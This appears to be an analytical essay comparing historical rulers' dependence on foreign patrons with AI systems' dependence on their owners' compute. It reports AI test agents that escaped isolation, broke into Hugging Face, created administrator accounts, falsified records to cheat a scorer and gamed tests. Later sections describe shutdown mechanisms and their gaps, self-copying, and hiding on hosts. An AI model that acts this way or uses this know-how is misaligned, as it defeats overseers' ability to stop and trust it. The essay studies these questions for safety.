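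A patron can't easily promise support and threaten to withdraw it at the same time. As Biddle (2017) puts it, the more a patron reassures its client, the less the client has to fear from ignoring the patron. A small threat can work better than a large one because the client has more reason to believe it. Suppose a patron values a reform at 20 and the client's survival at 100, and ending all aid would have a 50 percent chance of bringing the client down. The patron would lose 50 on average to win something worth 20, so the client has little reason to believe the threat. But the patron might lose only 5 by suspending one programme. If the client would lose 15 from the suspension and 10 from the reform, the client gives in.

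Ucko (2017), in *Article Review 69*, finds Ladwig's conclusion about El Salvador convincing, even rather obvious, but notes that only three of the 16 episodes Ladwig studied there involved inducement. He also doubts that either side was a single actor. Salvadoran presidents struggled to control their own army, and the Reagan White House resisted conditions that Congress wanted. In 1991, Washington restored military aid after rebels shot down an American helicopter. The army responded by attacking the rebels so hard that it endangered the peace talks Washington supported.

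Ucko adds that the patron may be wrong. In 1984 the United States pressured El Salvador into adopting austerity measures, which led thousands of people to protest while the economy barely grew. Another possible weakness in the evidence is that patrons may attach conditions mainly where they expect them to work.

### Diem and the suspended aid

Diem ruled South Vietnam for nine years with American money, weapons and military advisers. He needed them to fight a communist insurgency, but American officials had persuaded themselves that nobody else could hold the country together. *The Overthrow of Ngo Dinh Diem, May-Nov, 1963*, part of the US Defense Department's secret history known as the Pentagon Papers, concludes that the unreserved American commitment to Diem "reversed the real power relationship" and let him ignore American wishes. Diem had also eliminated his potential rivals at home,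 which, in Emerson's theory of dependence, made his patron more dependent on him by removing its alternatives.

In May 1963 government troops fired on a Buddhist protest in the city of Hue and killed nine people. American diplomats spent the summer urging Diem to make peace with the Buddhists, but he made only token concessions. On 21 August forces under his brother, Ngo Dinh Nhu, raided pagodas across the country and arrested more than 1,400 people. Two days later, generals who had begun to plan a coup asked the Americans for their position on it.

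The generals depended on American supplies too. According to U.S. Foreign Policy Perspective's *South Vietnam 1963*, they had not dared to move earlier because they feared alienating their main source of weapons and money. When General Duong Van Minh met a CIA officer on 29 August, he said that suspending economic aid would be a convincing sign of American support. The Americans did not suspend it, and two days later they learned that Minh had called off the coup. He had failed to win over the commander of the Saigon area, and he worried that the Americans had leaked his plans to Nhu.

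In early October President Kennedy suspended some aid, with the declared aim of making Diem remove Nhu and end the repression. The main cut was to a programme under which the United States paid for imports and the South Vietnamese government kept the local currency that importers paid for them. Kennedy also approved ending support for the special forces that had raided the pagodas unless they were put under the army's command. Officials chose cuts that would hurt the government without immediately weakening the war effort, and they did not announce the suspension, so that Diem could give way without losing face.

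The generals took the suspension as permission for a coup, which they began on 1 November. By late afternoon only the palace guard was still defending Diem. At 4:30 he phoned the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, to ask where the United States stood, and got a noncommittal answer. Soldiers killed him and Nhu the next day.

Diem fell about four weeks after Kennedy approved the aid cuts, very probably before he had run out of anything important. But his officers had stopped believing that the United States would punish them for removing him. The suspension was one sign of this. According to a summary on Kindex, William Colby, a senior CIA official, said the generals had also heard that the United States would stand aside and continue aid to a successor.

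The Pentagon Papers leave it unclear whether the administration meant the suspension as a signal to the generals. *New Light in a Dark Corner* (2020) argues that a White House tape released later suggests Kennedy was more willing to see Diem go than historians had thought. The coup did not produce an obedient client. The National Security Archive's *JFK and the Diem Coup* (2003) finds that American officials vastly overestimated their ability to control the generals, and the United States became more deeply involved in the war because it shared responsibility for the new government.

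### Najibullah after the Soviet army left

Mohammad Najibullah became the leader of Afghanistan's communist government in 1986. Soviet troops had been fighting mujahideen rebels on its behalf since 1979, and the last troops left in February 1989. Najibullah lasted more than three years after that, as Middle East Policy Council's *Lessons of the Soviet Withdrawal from Afghanistan* notes, although many observers had expected him to fall within months or even weeks.

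After withdrawing its soldiers from Afghanistan, the Soviet Union sent Najibullah's government large amounts of military equipment, including weapons from Soviet units leaving Eastern Europe, and enough food and fuel for the next two winters. The rebels' failure to unite or win quickly also helped him. Once that failure became obvious, fewer government soldiers defected and Najibullah found it much easier to recruit militias, according to Country Studies' *Stalemate*. The military historian Grau stresses that the withdrawal was orderly, and that the Soviets left behind a working government, an improved army and advisers to help it.

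Natural gas might have given Najibullah an independent income. Afghanistan exported $304 million worth to the Soviet Union in 1988, but the Soviets closed the wells before their troops had finished leaving. The Christian Science Monitor's *Looming Afghan Terror?* reported that this left Kabul almost totally dependent on Soviet money, and predicted that a financial crisis might bring down the government before the rebels could.

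That dependence became critical after August 1991, when a failed coup in Moscow discredited the Soviet officials who had supported Najibullah most strongly. On 13 September the Soviet Union, his only important patron, agreed with the United States to stop military aid to both sides from 1 January 1992. The agreement did not cover Pakistan, Saudi Arabia or Iran, which also helped the rebels (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

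Najibullah's government collapsed in April 1992, less than four months after the cutoff. Kabul was short of food and fuel, but the army had enough supplies to fight indefinitely and was still better equipped than the rebels. Country Studies' *The Fall of Kabul, April 1992* calls the collapse a classic loss of morale. Najibullah had paid militias to defend much of the north, and early in 1992 their most important commander, Abdul Rashid Dostum, changed sides. Other senior officers made their own deals with rebel groups. In March Najibullah announced that he would step down, which gave everyone who still served him a reason to find another protector.

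Ammunition can be stored for years, but the stockpile could not help much with militias that expected regular pay or officers who wanted to be on the winning side the following year.

### The Afghan republic and its mechanics

The government that the United States supported in Kabul after 2001 fell even sooner once its patron began to leave. *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), puts American security assistance since 2002 at nearly $90 billion, which was meant to build a force that could sustain itself. In April 2021 President Biden announced that American troops would leave by September. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, before the last American troops had left.

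SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) describes how Afghan units ran short of supplies after the United States withdrew aircraft maintenance contractors, even though it was still promising money. The army could not move its stocks of American weapons and supplies by road fast enough, so it relied on aircraft. Foreign contractors did much of the maintenance on those aircraft, and in May 2021 the United States decided to withdraw the contractors from Afghan bases. Fewer aircraft were then fit to fly, and units complained that they lacked ammunition, food and water because the supplies, many of which were in the wrong place, did not reach them.

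This dependence went back years. According to Air University's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force*, the United States had built an Afghan army that relied on air power, as its own did, without giving Afghans an air force they could maintain. *Contractors, clumsy logistics and collapse of ANDSF*, an opinion article in The Express Tribune, points out that Afghan crews were used to Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters, but the Americans also gave them more complex Black Hawks, which they had no experience of maintaining. The inspector general, quoted in Task & Purpose, reported that the air force was not expected to be self-sufficient until at least 2030.

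The inspector general warned the Defense Department in January 2021 that the Afghan air force could not survive without American help, according to PBS's *Watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse ahead of U.S. pullout*. An audit by SIGAR urged commanders to finish a plan for maintenance in case the contractors had to leave. In 2019, contractors had already lost access to an air base in western Afghanistan because a rule barred them from bases that American or allied forces did not control, Defense One (2022) reports. Under such a rule, removing the troops from a base also removes its mechanics, even if no one intends it.

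It is hard to say how much of the collapse was due to maintenance. The National Interest's *White House Report on Afghan Withdrawal Ignores Contractors* cites an inspector general's finding that many Afghans saw the February 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban as a sign that the United States was giving up on the country. A soldier who expects his government to fall has good reason to surrender early, even if its helicopters work. In the last days, hundreds of air force personnel flew dozens of aircraft to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, so some working aircraft were lost to desertion.

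The comparison with Najibullah is still informative because his patron withdrew its soldiers and kept sending supplies, while the republic lost its patron's soldiers and mechanics at the same time. But he also faced divided rebels and the republic faced fairly united ones, so maintenance can't explain the whole difference.

### De Gaulle in London

Charles de Gaulle began with less than any of these rulers and ended up governing France. He was a recently promoted general and a junior minister when he flew to London on 17 June 1940, as the French government prepared to ask Germany for an armistice. The next day he called on the French to keep fighting, speaking on the BBC with the British cabinet's permission. Britain recognised him as leader of the Free French later that month, and in August it agreed to finance his forces. He also relied on British aircraft and ships to travel, and on British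 communications to reach his followers abroad.

De Gaulle quickly began to gain territory. In late August 1940 Chad, French Cameroon and most of French Equatorial Africa joined him. Félix Éboué, the governor of Chad, brought his colony over voluntarily, while a few of de Gaulle's officers took control in Cameroon. De Gaulle tried to win over Dakar in September but failed. The African colonies were poor, but they gave him soldiers, some revenue and a capital in Brazzaville, with its own radio station. They also gave Britain something to lose, because British aircraft flying to Egypt refuelled in Chad.

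Charles de Gaulle was a difficult client. In August 1941, after a dispute over Syria, he told an American reporter that Britain was in effect carrying on a wartime deal with Hitler. Churchill ordered officials to avoid him and kept him off the BBC, but the two men made up within weeks. The Soviet Union also recognised de Gaulle in the month they reconciled. In June 1942, when he feared that the British and Americans meant to push him aside, he asked the Soviet ambassador whether Moscow would take in him and his movement if he broke with London. He did not break with London, so he never had to find out what Moscow would offer.

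The United States preferred General Henri Giraud to Charles de Gaulle, and in May 1943 Churchill suggested from Washington that Britain drop de Gaulle. The British cabinet refused, partly because it thought de Gaulle had too much support in France to be dropped. His envoy, Jean Moulin, had brought together the main resistance groups, which backed de Gaulle that month. De Gaulle then moved to Algiers, where he at first shared the leadership with Giraud, but by November he had forced Giraud out of it. He entered Paris in August 1944.

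De Gaulle never stopped depending on the Allies, whose armies did most of the fighting that freed France. But he used British help to gain supporters who would stay with him if Britain dropped him. This method was unreliable. The Polish government in London also had soldiers abroad and a large resistance movement at home, but Soviet troops occupied Poland, and Britain stopped recognizing the government in July 1945.

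### What helped clients last

| Client | What the patron supplied | What it withdrew | How long the client lasted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diem | Money, weapons, advisers | Some economic aid, October 1963 | About four weeks | His generals took the cuts as permission for a coup |
| Najibullah | Troops, money, weapons, food, fuel | Troops by February 1989; aid from January 1992 | Over three years without the troops, under four months without the aid | Militias and officers changed sides |
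| Afghan republic | Troops, money, weapons, aircraft maintenance | Troops and contractors, from May 2021 | About three months | Supplies did not reach units, and soldiers expected defeat |
| De Gaulle | Money, broadcasting, transport, communications | Airtime and official contact, briefly in 1941 | He outlasted his dependence on Britain | Territory, French support and other backers |

Diem and Najibullah each kept power for years with supplies from abroad, and de Gaulle gained power that way. This also counts against the claim that human power-seekers succeeded with resources they controlled. The cases better support the rest of the argument from dependence, since three of the four clients fell soon after their patrons withdrew something important. The factors that let some clients last longer than others apply unevenly to AI.

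Najibullah's stock of weapons would have lasted for years. An AI system has almost no comparable reserve, because its chips use electricity continuously. A data centre that draws 300 megawatts would need roughly 80,000 litres of diesel an hour to run on generators, or almost two million litres a day. Stored fuel also wouldn't help if the owner turned off the chips.

Someone can store an AI system's weights without electricity for ten years and then start new instances from them, while a ruler who loses power often loses his life too. A document described in a National Security Archive briefing, which Asia Times republished, suggests that the South Vietnamese generals killed Diem because they feared Washington might change its mind and put him back in power. People who wanted to get rid of an AI system permanently would have a similar reason to delete its weights as well as stop its instances.

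AI hardware also needs skilled technicians, but their absence might take a long time to matter. If 5 percent of the chips in a data centre failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still be in use after 13 years, provided the software could regroup the working ones. Cooling is a more immediate problem, since one failed pump could force a whole room of chips to shut down. The system might diagnose the fault but have no way to fit a new pump. Withdrawing technicians is therefore a slow and unpredictable way to stop an AI system, though it would make long-term survival without people very difficult.

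The Soviet Union gave de Gaulle a possible second patron, though not a very firm one, while Najibullah had nobody to replace the Soviet Union. For an AI system, a second patron is another company that has the weights and enough suitable chips, and is willing to host it.

Rulers who depended on a foreign patron could also draw on local supporters who had their own food, land or rifles. An AI system's nearest equivalent is its users and the staff who run it. Users can complain, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but they can't keep a model running on the company's machines. If they have the weights and their own chips, their support is more like the support de Gaulle had in Chad. Staff loyal to the system could also delay a shutdown.

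A ruler's supporters can also leave before the supplies stop. Diem's officers and Najibullah's militias acted on what they expected to happen next, so a partial withdrawal of aid had much larger effects than the missing aid alone would have had. Chips keep running even when their owner seems likely to cut the power, so partly withdrawing an AI system's compute should have more predictable effects, unless the other companies the system depends on take the withdrawal as a warning and drop it too.

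American officials put up with South Vietnam's Ngo Dinh Diem for years because they saw no alternative to him. An owner who could not manage without an AI system might be just as tolerant, but the owner could also retrain the system, restrict what it may do, or go back to an earlier version. The United States had no such options with Diem.

An owner also doesn't need the system to believe a threat, since stopping an instance works whether or not the system expected it. Credibility matters more between companies. Suppose a cloud company wants an AI developer to fix a safety problem, but has told its investors that it can't afford to lose the developer's business. The developer may ignore a threat to end the whole contract, much as Diem ignored American warnings. It might take more notice if the company threatened to suspend 5 percent of the developer's chips unless it passed a particular test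 by a fixed date. Ucko quotes similar advice from Ladwig, who recommends that patrons set unambiguous goals, measures that are easy to check and clear deadlines.

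## When an owner can switch an AI system off

An owner doesn't need to make a believable threat in order to stop an AI system, but does need to be able to stop it. The third premise of the argument from dependence is that owners can withdraw what a system runs on quickly and at bearable cost. For that to be true in a particular case, five conditions have to hold:

1. The owner notices in time that something is wrong.
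2. The owner can trace the activity to a particular system and to the machines it runs on.
3. The owner has a means of stopping it that still works.
4. Whoever wants to stop it has the authority to do so.
5. They are willing to bear the cost.

If any one of these five conditions fails, the system keeps running. If each holds 90 percent of the time and they are independent, all five hold 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). In practice they are probably linked, since a company that relies heavily on a system may be slow both to look for trouble and to act on it. With each condition still at 90 percent, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 50 percent, if no two ever fail together, to 90 percent, if all five always fail together.

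Improving the weakest condition helps most. Suppose the owner notices only 30 percent of problems and each of the other four conditions holds 90 percent of the time. The owner can stop the system about 20 percent of the time. A perfect off switch would raise that only to 22 percent, but noticing twice as many problems would raise it to 39 percent.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they improvised a shared message board, got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI describes that model as comparable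 in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

Two staff members of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation but could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation's scope did not include how OpenAI handled the incident.

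The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call responders advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of a shared service, and take it offline |
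| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents get online again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, stops the tests and informs Hugging Face |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
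| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed |

The models ran in OpenAI's own research environment. The agents used some outsiders' accounts and machines to store files and relay traffic, but they still needed OpenAI's compute for every step. This dependence put OpenAI in about as strong a position to switch them off as an owner could have, yet the first containment measures came twelve days after the agents got online.

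OpenAI noticed parts of the problem early, but at the beginning of July the managers responsible for detecting incidents did not realise that agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered. The advice on 27 June was a failure of judgement by people who had already noticed the activity and traced it to the right test. A year earlier, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that the industry had no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, an on-call engineer has to decide whether an odd-looking alert justifies interrupting a colleague's experiment.

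The attack was harder to trace because Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not whose agents were responsible, while OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents, did not know what they had done. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies realised that OpenAI's agents were responsible three days later, when OpenAI found stolen credentials in files the agents had stored and Hugging Face recognised them.

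OpenAI's means of stopping the agents worked once it used them, but were less secure than they should have been. On 19 July, agents in further tests gained administrator rights over part of the company's cloud infrastructure. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and started rebuilding the affected systems. OpenAI took another nine days to find and shut down the last version of the main model, which shows why an owner with many copies of a model needs an accurate list of where they are.

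Authority and potential losses were probably not serious obstacles here. OpenAI owned the experiment, no customers relied on the main model, and stopping on 27 June would have meant losing some research time. The intrusion is therefore poor evidence about whether a company would switch off a profitable product, but it shows that an owner can be days late even when it would lose little by stopping.

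The attack had lost most of its force by 12 July, a week before OpenAI noticed it. Wijk and colleagues say this was partly because the attack lacked useful results and partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. In that sense the agents' dependence did restrain them, although nobody had decided to stop them. A run that ends unless someone renews it will eventually stop even if its owner notices nothing.

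But the agents that stopped had left messages, tools and credentials behind. On 19 July agents running a different model found some of this material and used it to regain administrator access.

### Bad security or rebellion

There is a strong case for calling the Hugging Face breach negligent security rather than a rebellion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents were trying to pass a test. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they searched for clues about how the scoring worked.

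OpenAI also found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This supports the view that ordinary precautions would have prevented much of the trouble, though the company made the measurement itself, after the event.

According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one.

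OpenAI could have been negligent and the agents could also have behaved badly, so these readings don't really conflict. The agents were not trying very hard to hide from people, which is the important fact for the third premise. They tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and some of these attempts succeeded in about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. But wherever the agents explained this, they were trying to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI took twelve days to contain agents that were openly discussing their plans on its own systems, and it would probably have taken longer if they had been hiding from its staff.

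### Pauses and a 35-second stop

OpenAI paused some of its own work several times in 2026, beginning before it discovered the July intrusion. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day it began containing that incident, describes a model built for long-running tasks that had taken unwanted actions during limited internal use. By then OpenAI had paused access to the model, built new tests and monitoring, and let some staff use it again. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

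In the next incident, in September, a research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff were confused about whether to stop it and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

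OpenAI then paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that the company resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The pauses after the intrusion are decent evidence that a leading developer will pause work at some loss to itself, at least for days or weeks and under heavy public scrutiny. But they affected models in development, not the products that earned most of OpenAI's money.

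On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut a research job off from its model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job gets an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room denies permission, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

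The 35 seconds reported in headlines is the maximum delay between an order to stop and the last output. To handle the volume of requests, the system stores recent permissions briefly instead of rechecking them each time, so a cancelled job may continue for a short time. OpenAI says it wants to reduce the delay to zero.

Two features of the design would have helped earlier in the year. Control Room acts where the model produces its output, so it doesn't rely on the job's own program to carry out a command. If Control Room fails, models stop responding until it is back, so an agent could not keep itself running by crashing the service. In mid-November this second feature already applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

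It is less clear how well Control Room works in practice. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or said how often the system has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. A program that the agent started earlier, such as one sending 10,000 emails, may also keep running after the model is stopped.

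Control Room mostly improves the third condition, a working means of stopping the system. A faster switch would have saved almost none of the twelve days between the agents getting online in July and the first containment. In September, a faster switch would have helped only if someone, or the monitor, had given the order promptly. Letting the monitor give orders itself removes the delay caused by a confused reviewer, but if it stops too many harmless jobs, it will annoy researchers, who may then want to limit its authority.

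Better monitoring also takes more compute. OpenAI estimates that its continuous monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the jobs it covers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A company short of chips gives up a noticeable amount of research to run this monitoring, and will be tempted to cut back on it if its competitors don't do it too.

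### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government had already caused a much larger switch-off in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, although it said hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled model.

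The government caused the suspension, and Anthropic chose to apply it to everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the directive, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department later lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July. The models had been unavailable for about 18 days.

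Neither model had resisted control or escaped. As Anthropic understood it, the government was worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic thought the evidence was weak because the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It obeyed, but argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a transparent process set out in law.

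The suspension shows that a developer can withdraw a very popular model at short notice when the law requires it. Withdrawal might be harder in a worse emergency. In this case, the government named the models, so nobody had to work out which system was responsible, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers had a substitute.

### Who else may order a stop

An export rule about foreigners is a clumsy way to switch off a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the episode as a reason for a bill they introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In their announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they noted that nothing currently requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to intervene.

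The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to keep the ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The rules could also include milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving essential services to an earlier version.

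The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also count. The secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate.

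A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. It would have to preserve the model's weights, which would help investigators but also make it possible for someone to restart the system.

Under the bill described in Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company, not the government, would switch the system off when ordered to, and officials could then check that it had done so. A cloud company that only rents out chips would probably fall outside the bill, even though it might be able to stop the same model by cutting off its tenant.

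The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. By comparison, Anthropic's original lease of Colossus 1 came to about $41 million a day. A company that expected to lose more than $20 million a day by shutting down might prefer to pay the fine, though it would also risk a lawsuit from the Attorney General and a great deal of public anger.

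The bill would help most with the fourth condition, authority. It would help less with the first, because Homeland Security would often learn of an incident from the company, which would have up to 15 days after discovering it to file a report. An attack like the agents' three-day attack on Hugging Face's production systems could be over before the report arrived.

The bill might not have covered that attack. A covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that breaking into another company no longer counts as testing. But the exclusion seems a serious gap, since developers may first discover dangerous behaviour in models they have not yet released.

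On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the end of the year, and he was due to join the Democratic leadership in January.

The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern models on the European market, and the act exempts research and testing before a model's release there. So they would do little about an unreleased model in an American laboratory, and withdrawing a model from sale in Europe would not stop instances running elsewhere.

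### A system on many hosts

In all these cases, one developer knows, or can find out, where its model is running. The conditions are much harder to meet if a system is running on many hosts' machines, especially if some of the hosts don't know it is there.

Suppose 100 hosts each have a 99 percent chance, independently, of meeting all five conditions. The chance that all 100 will stop the system is 37 percent. If each host's chance is 59 percent, as in the example at the start, the chance that all 100 will stop it is practically zero.

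However, the owners may not need to stop every instance. If the 100 hosts are of similar size and 59 of them remove the system, it loses more than half its compute. If five large data centres hold most of the compute, stopping those five could leave the system with too little to do much harm. The remaining instances would matter more if they could find new hosts faster than the old ones removed them.

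Tracing would also be harder with many hosts. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise four times in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Many thought that if it was a rogue agent, an effective response might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so widely. These are opinions about an invented scenario, but the confusion over blame is believable because Hugging Face spent several days in July without knowing who had attacked it.

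If the hosts can't or won't stop a system one by one, a government might consider measures that affect all of them. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND paper, considers three that a country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice:

- an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth
- a shutdown of the global internet
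- specialised "tool AI" to fight the rogue system

*No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025) reports that a paper found none of the options it examined reliable, and that all of them carried huge uncertainties and the risk of catastrophic collateral damage.

An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable data centres across a continent would probably also disable hospitals, water pumps and much of the electricity grid, while some shielded equipment might survive. The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks and has no central switch. Cutting the links between them would stop instances of an AI system from communicating, but each could keep running wherever it had chips and power, and the people trying to find them would lose their own communications. Using a tool AI against the system would do less damage if it worked, but the tool would have to find and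 defeat a more general system on machines that belong to thousands of owners, and nobody has shown that it could.

The damage these measures would do also makes it harder to decide to use them. Suppose a global internet shutdown would do 100 units of damage and have a 30 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would do 1,000. If officials are certain that the catastrophe is coming, the shutdown prevents 300 units of damage on average and is justified. If they think the threat has only a 20 percent chance of being real, it prevents 60 on average and is not justified. They would probably wait for better evidence, and the system could keep spreading in the meantime.

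## Whether an AI system could stop being a tenant

An AI system that has spread to a hundred hosts still runs on machines other people own, so the second premise of the argument from dependence still holds. To stop being a tenant, a system would have to keep its chips, power and repairs going without human labour, and also keep people from taking them away. Some experts think AI systems could begin changing hosts very soon. Forecasts of when they could do without people range from under ten years to never.

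### Why copying matters

Ludovico Sforza lost Milan for good when the French caught him among the Swiss. If exact copies of him had been waiting in ten other cities, the French would have had to catch all of them too. No human ruler has had such copies. A ruler could name an heir, but heirs have their own aims, and al-Mutawakkil's son was probably in the plot that killed his father.

Copying an AI model takes little time. If its weights fill one terabyte, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move them in about 13 minutes, and a 100-megabit household connection can do it in about 22 hours. A developer can make copying slower and easier to notice by capping how much data leaves the building.

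A copy does not keep an instance running after someone switches that instance off. If a system is working towards some outcome in the world, another instance with the same objective can carry on, so stopping the first one achieves little. But a copy in another country does not help an instance whose only objective is to finish its own task, such as ordering a pump for the factory.

A copy that escaped would also fall behind newer models. Training a better version takes far more compute than running the current one, so the copy would probably stay the same while developers built stronger models. The people looking for it could use those models in their search.

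### What a new host has to supply

Somebody has to pay for a new host's chips, electricity and connection, unless the host doesn't know the system is there. The table gives rough figures for one running copy.

| What the host supplies | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | One good home computer | A group of eight or more specialised chips |
| Electricity | A few hundred watts | About 10 kilowatts, as much as eight American homes use on average |
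| Connection | Household broadband | The same, plus very fast links between the chips |
| Payment | A slightly higher electricity bill | Perhaps $200,000 a year in rent |
| Concealment | Easy to overlook | Harder, because the chips are expensive and other customers want them |

The figures for a large model are based on one terabyte of weights, which would just fit in the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. At $3 an hour per chip, renting them costs about $210,000 a year.

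In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls the spread of today's best models from country to country "completely unrealistic". He argues that they need massive data centres and that very few places could host them. This is true of a model that serves millions of customers, but a single copy may need much less. Colossus 1 alone has enough chips for about 27,000 groups of eight. Thickstun is still right that hosts are scarce, since most of the world's computers could not run such a model.

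### Tests of replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured some of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other machines. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best model of early 2023 succeeded on its tests less than 5 percent of the time, while two models had passed 60 percent by summer 2025. AISI used simplified tasks and thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models did better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and compute, than at copying themselves and keeping their access afterwards. AISI had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself.

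A model would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If there were four steps, each with an independent 60 percent chance of success, one attempt would succeed 13 percent of the time. Ten attempts would give a 75 percent chance of at least one success, although each failure might alert someone. AISI's results are more than a year old and models have improved quickly since, so the results are better evidence of a trend than of what the best models can do now.

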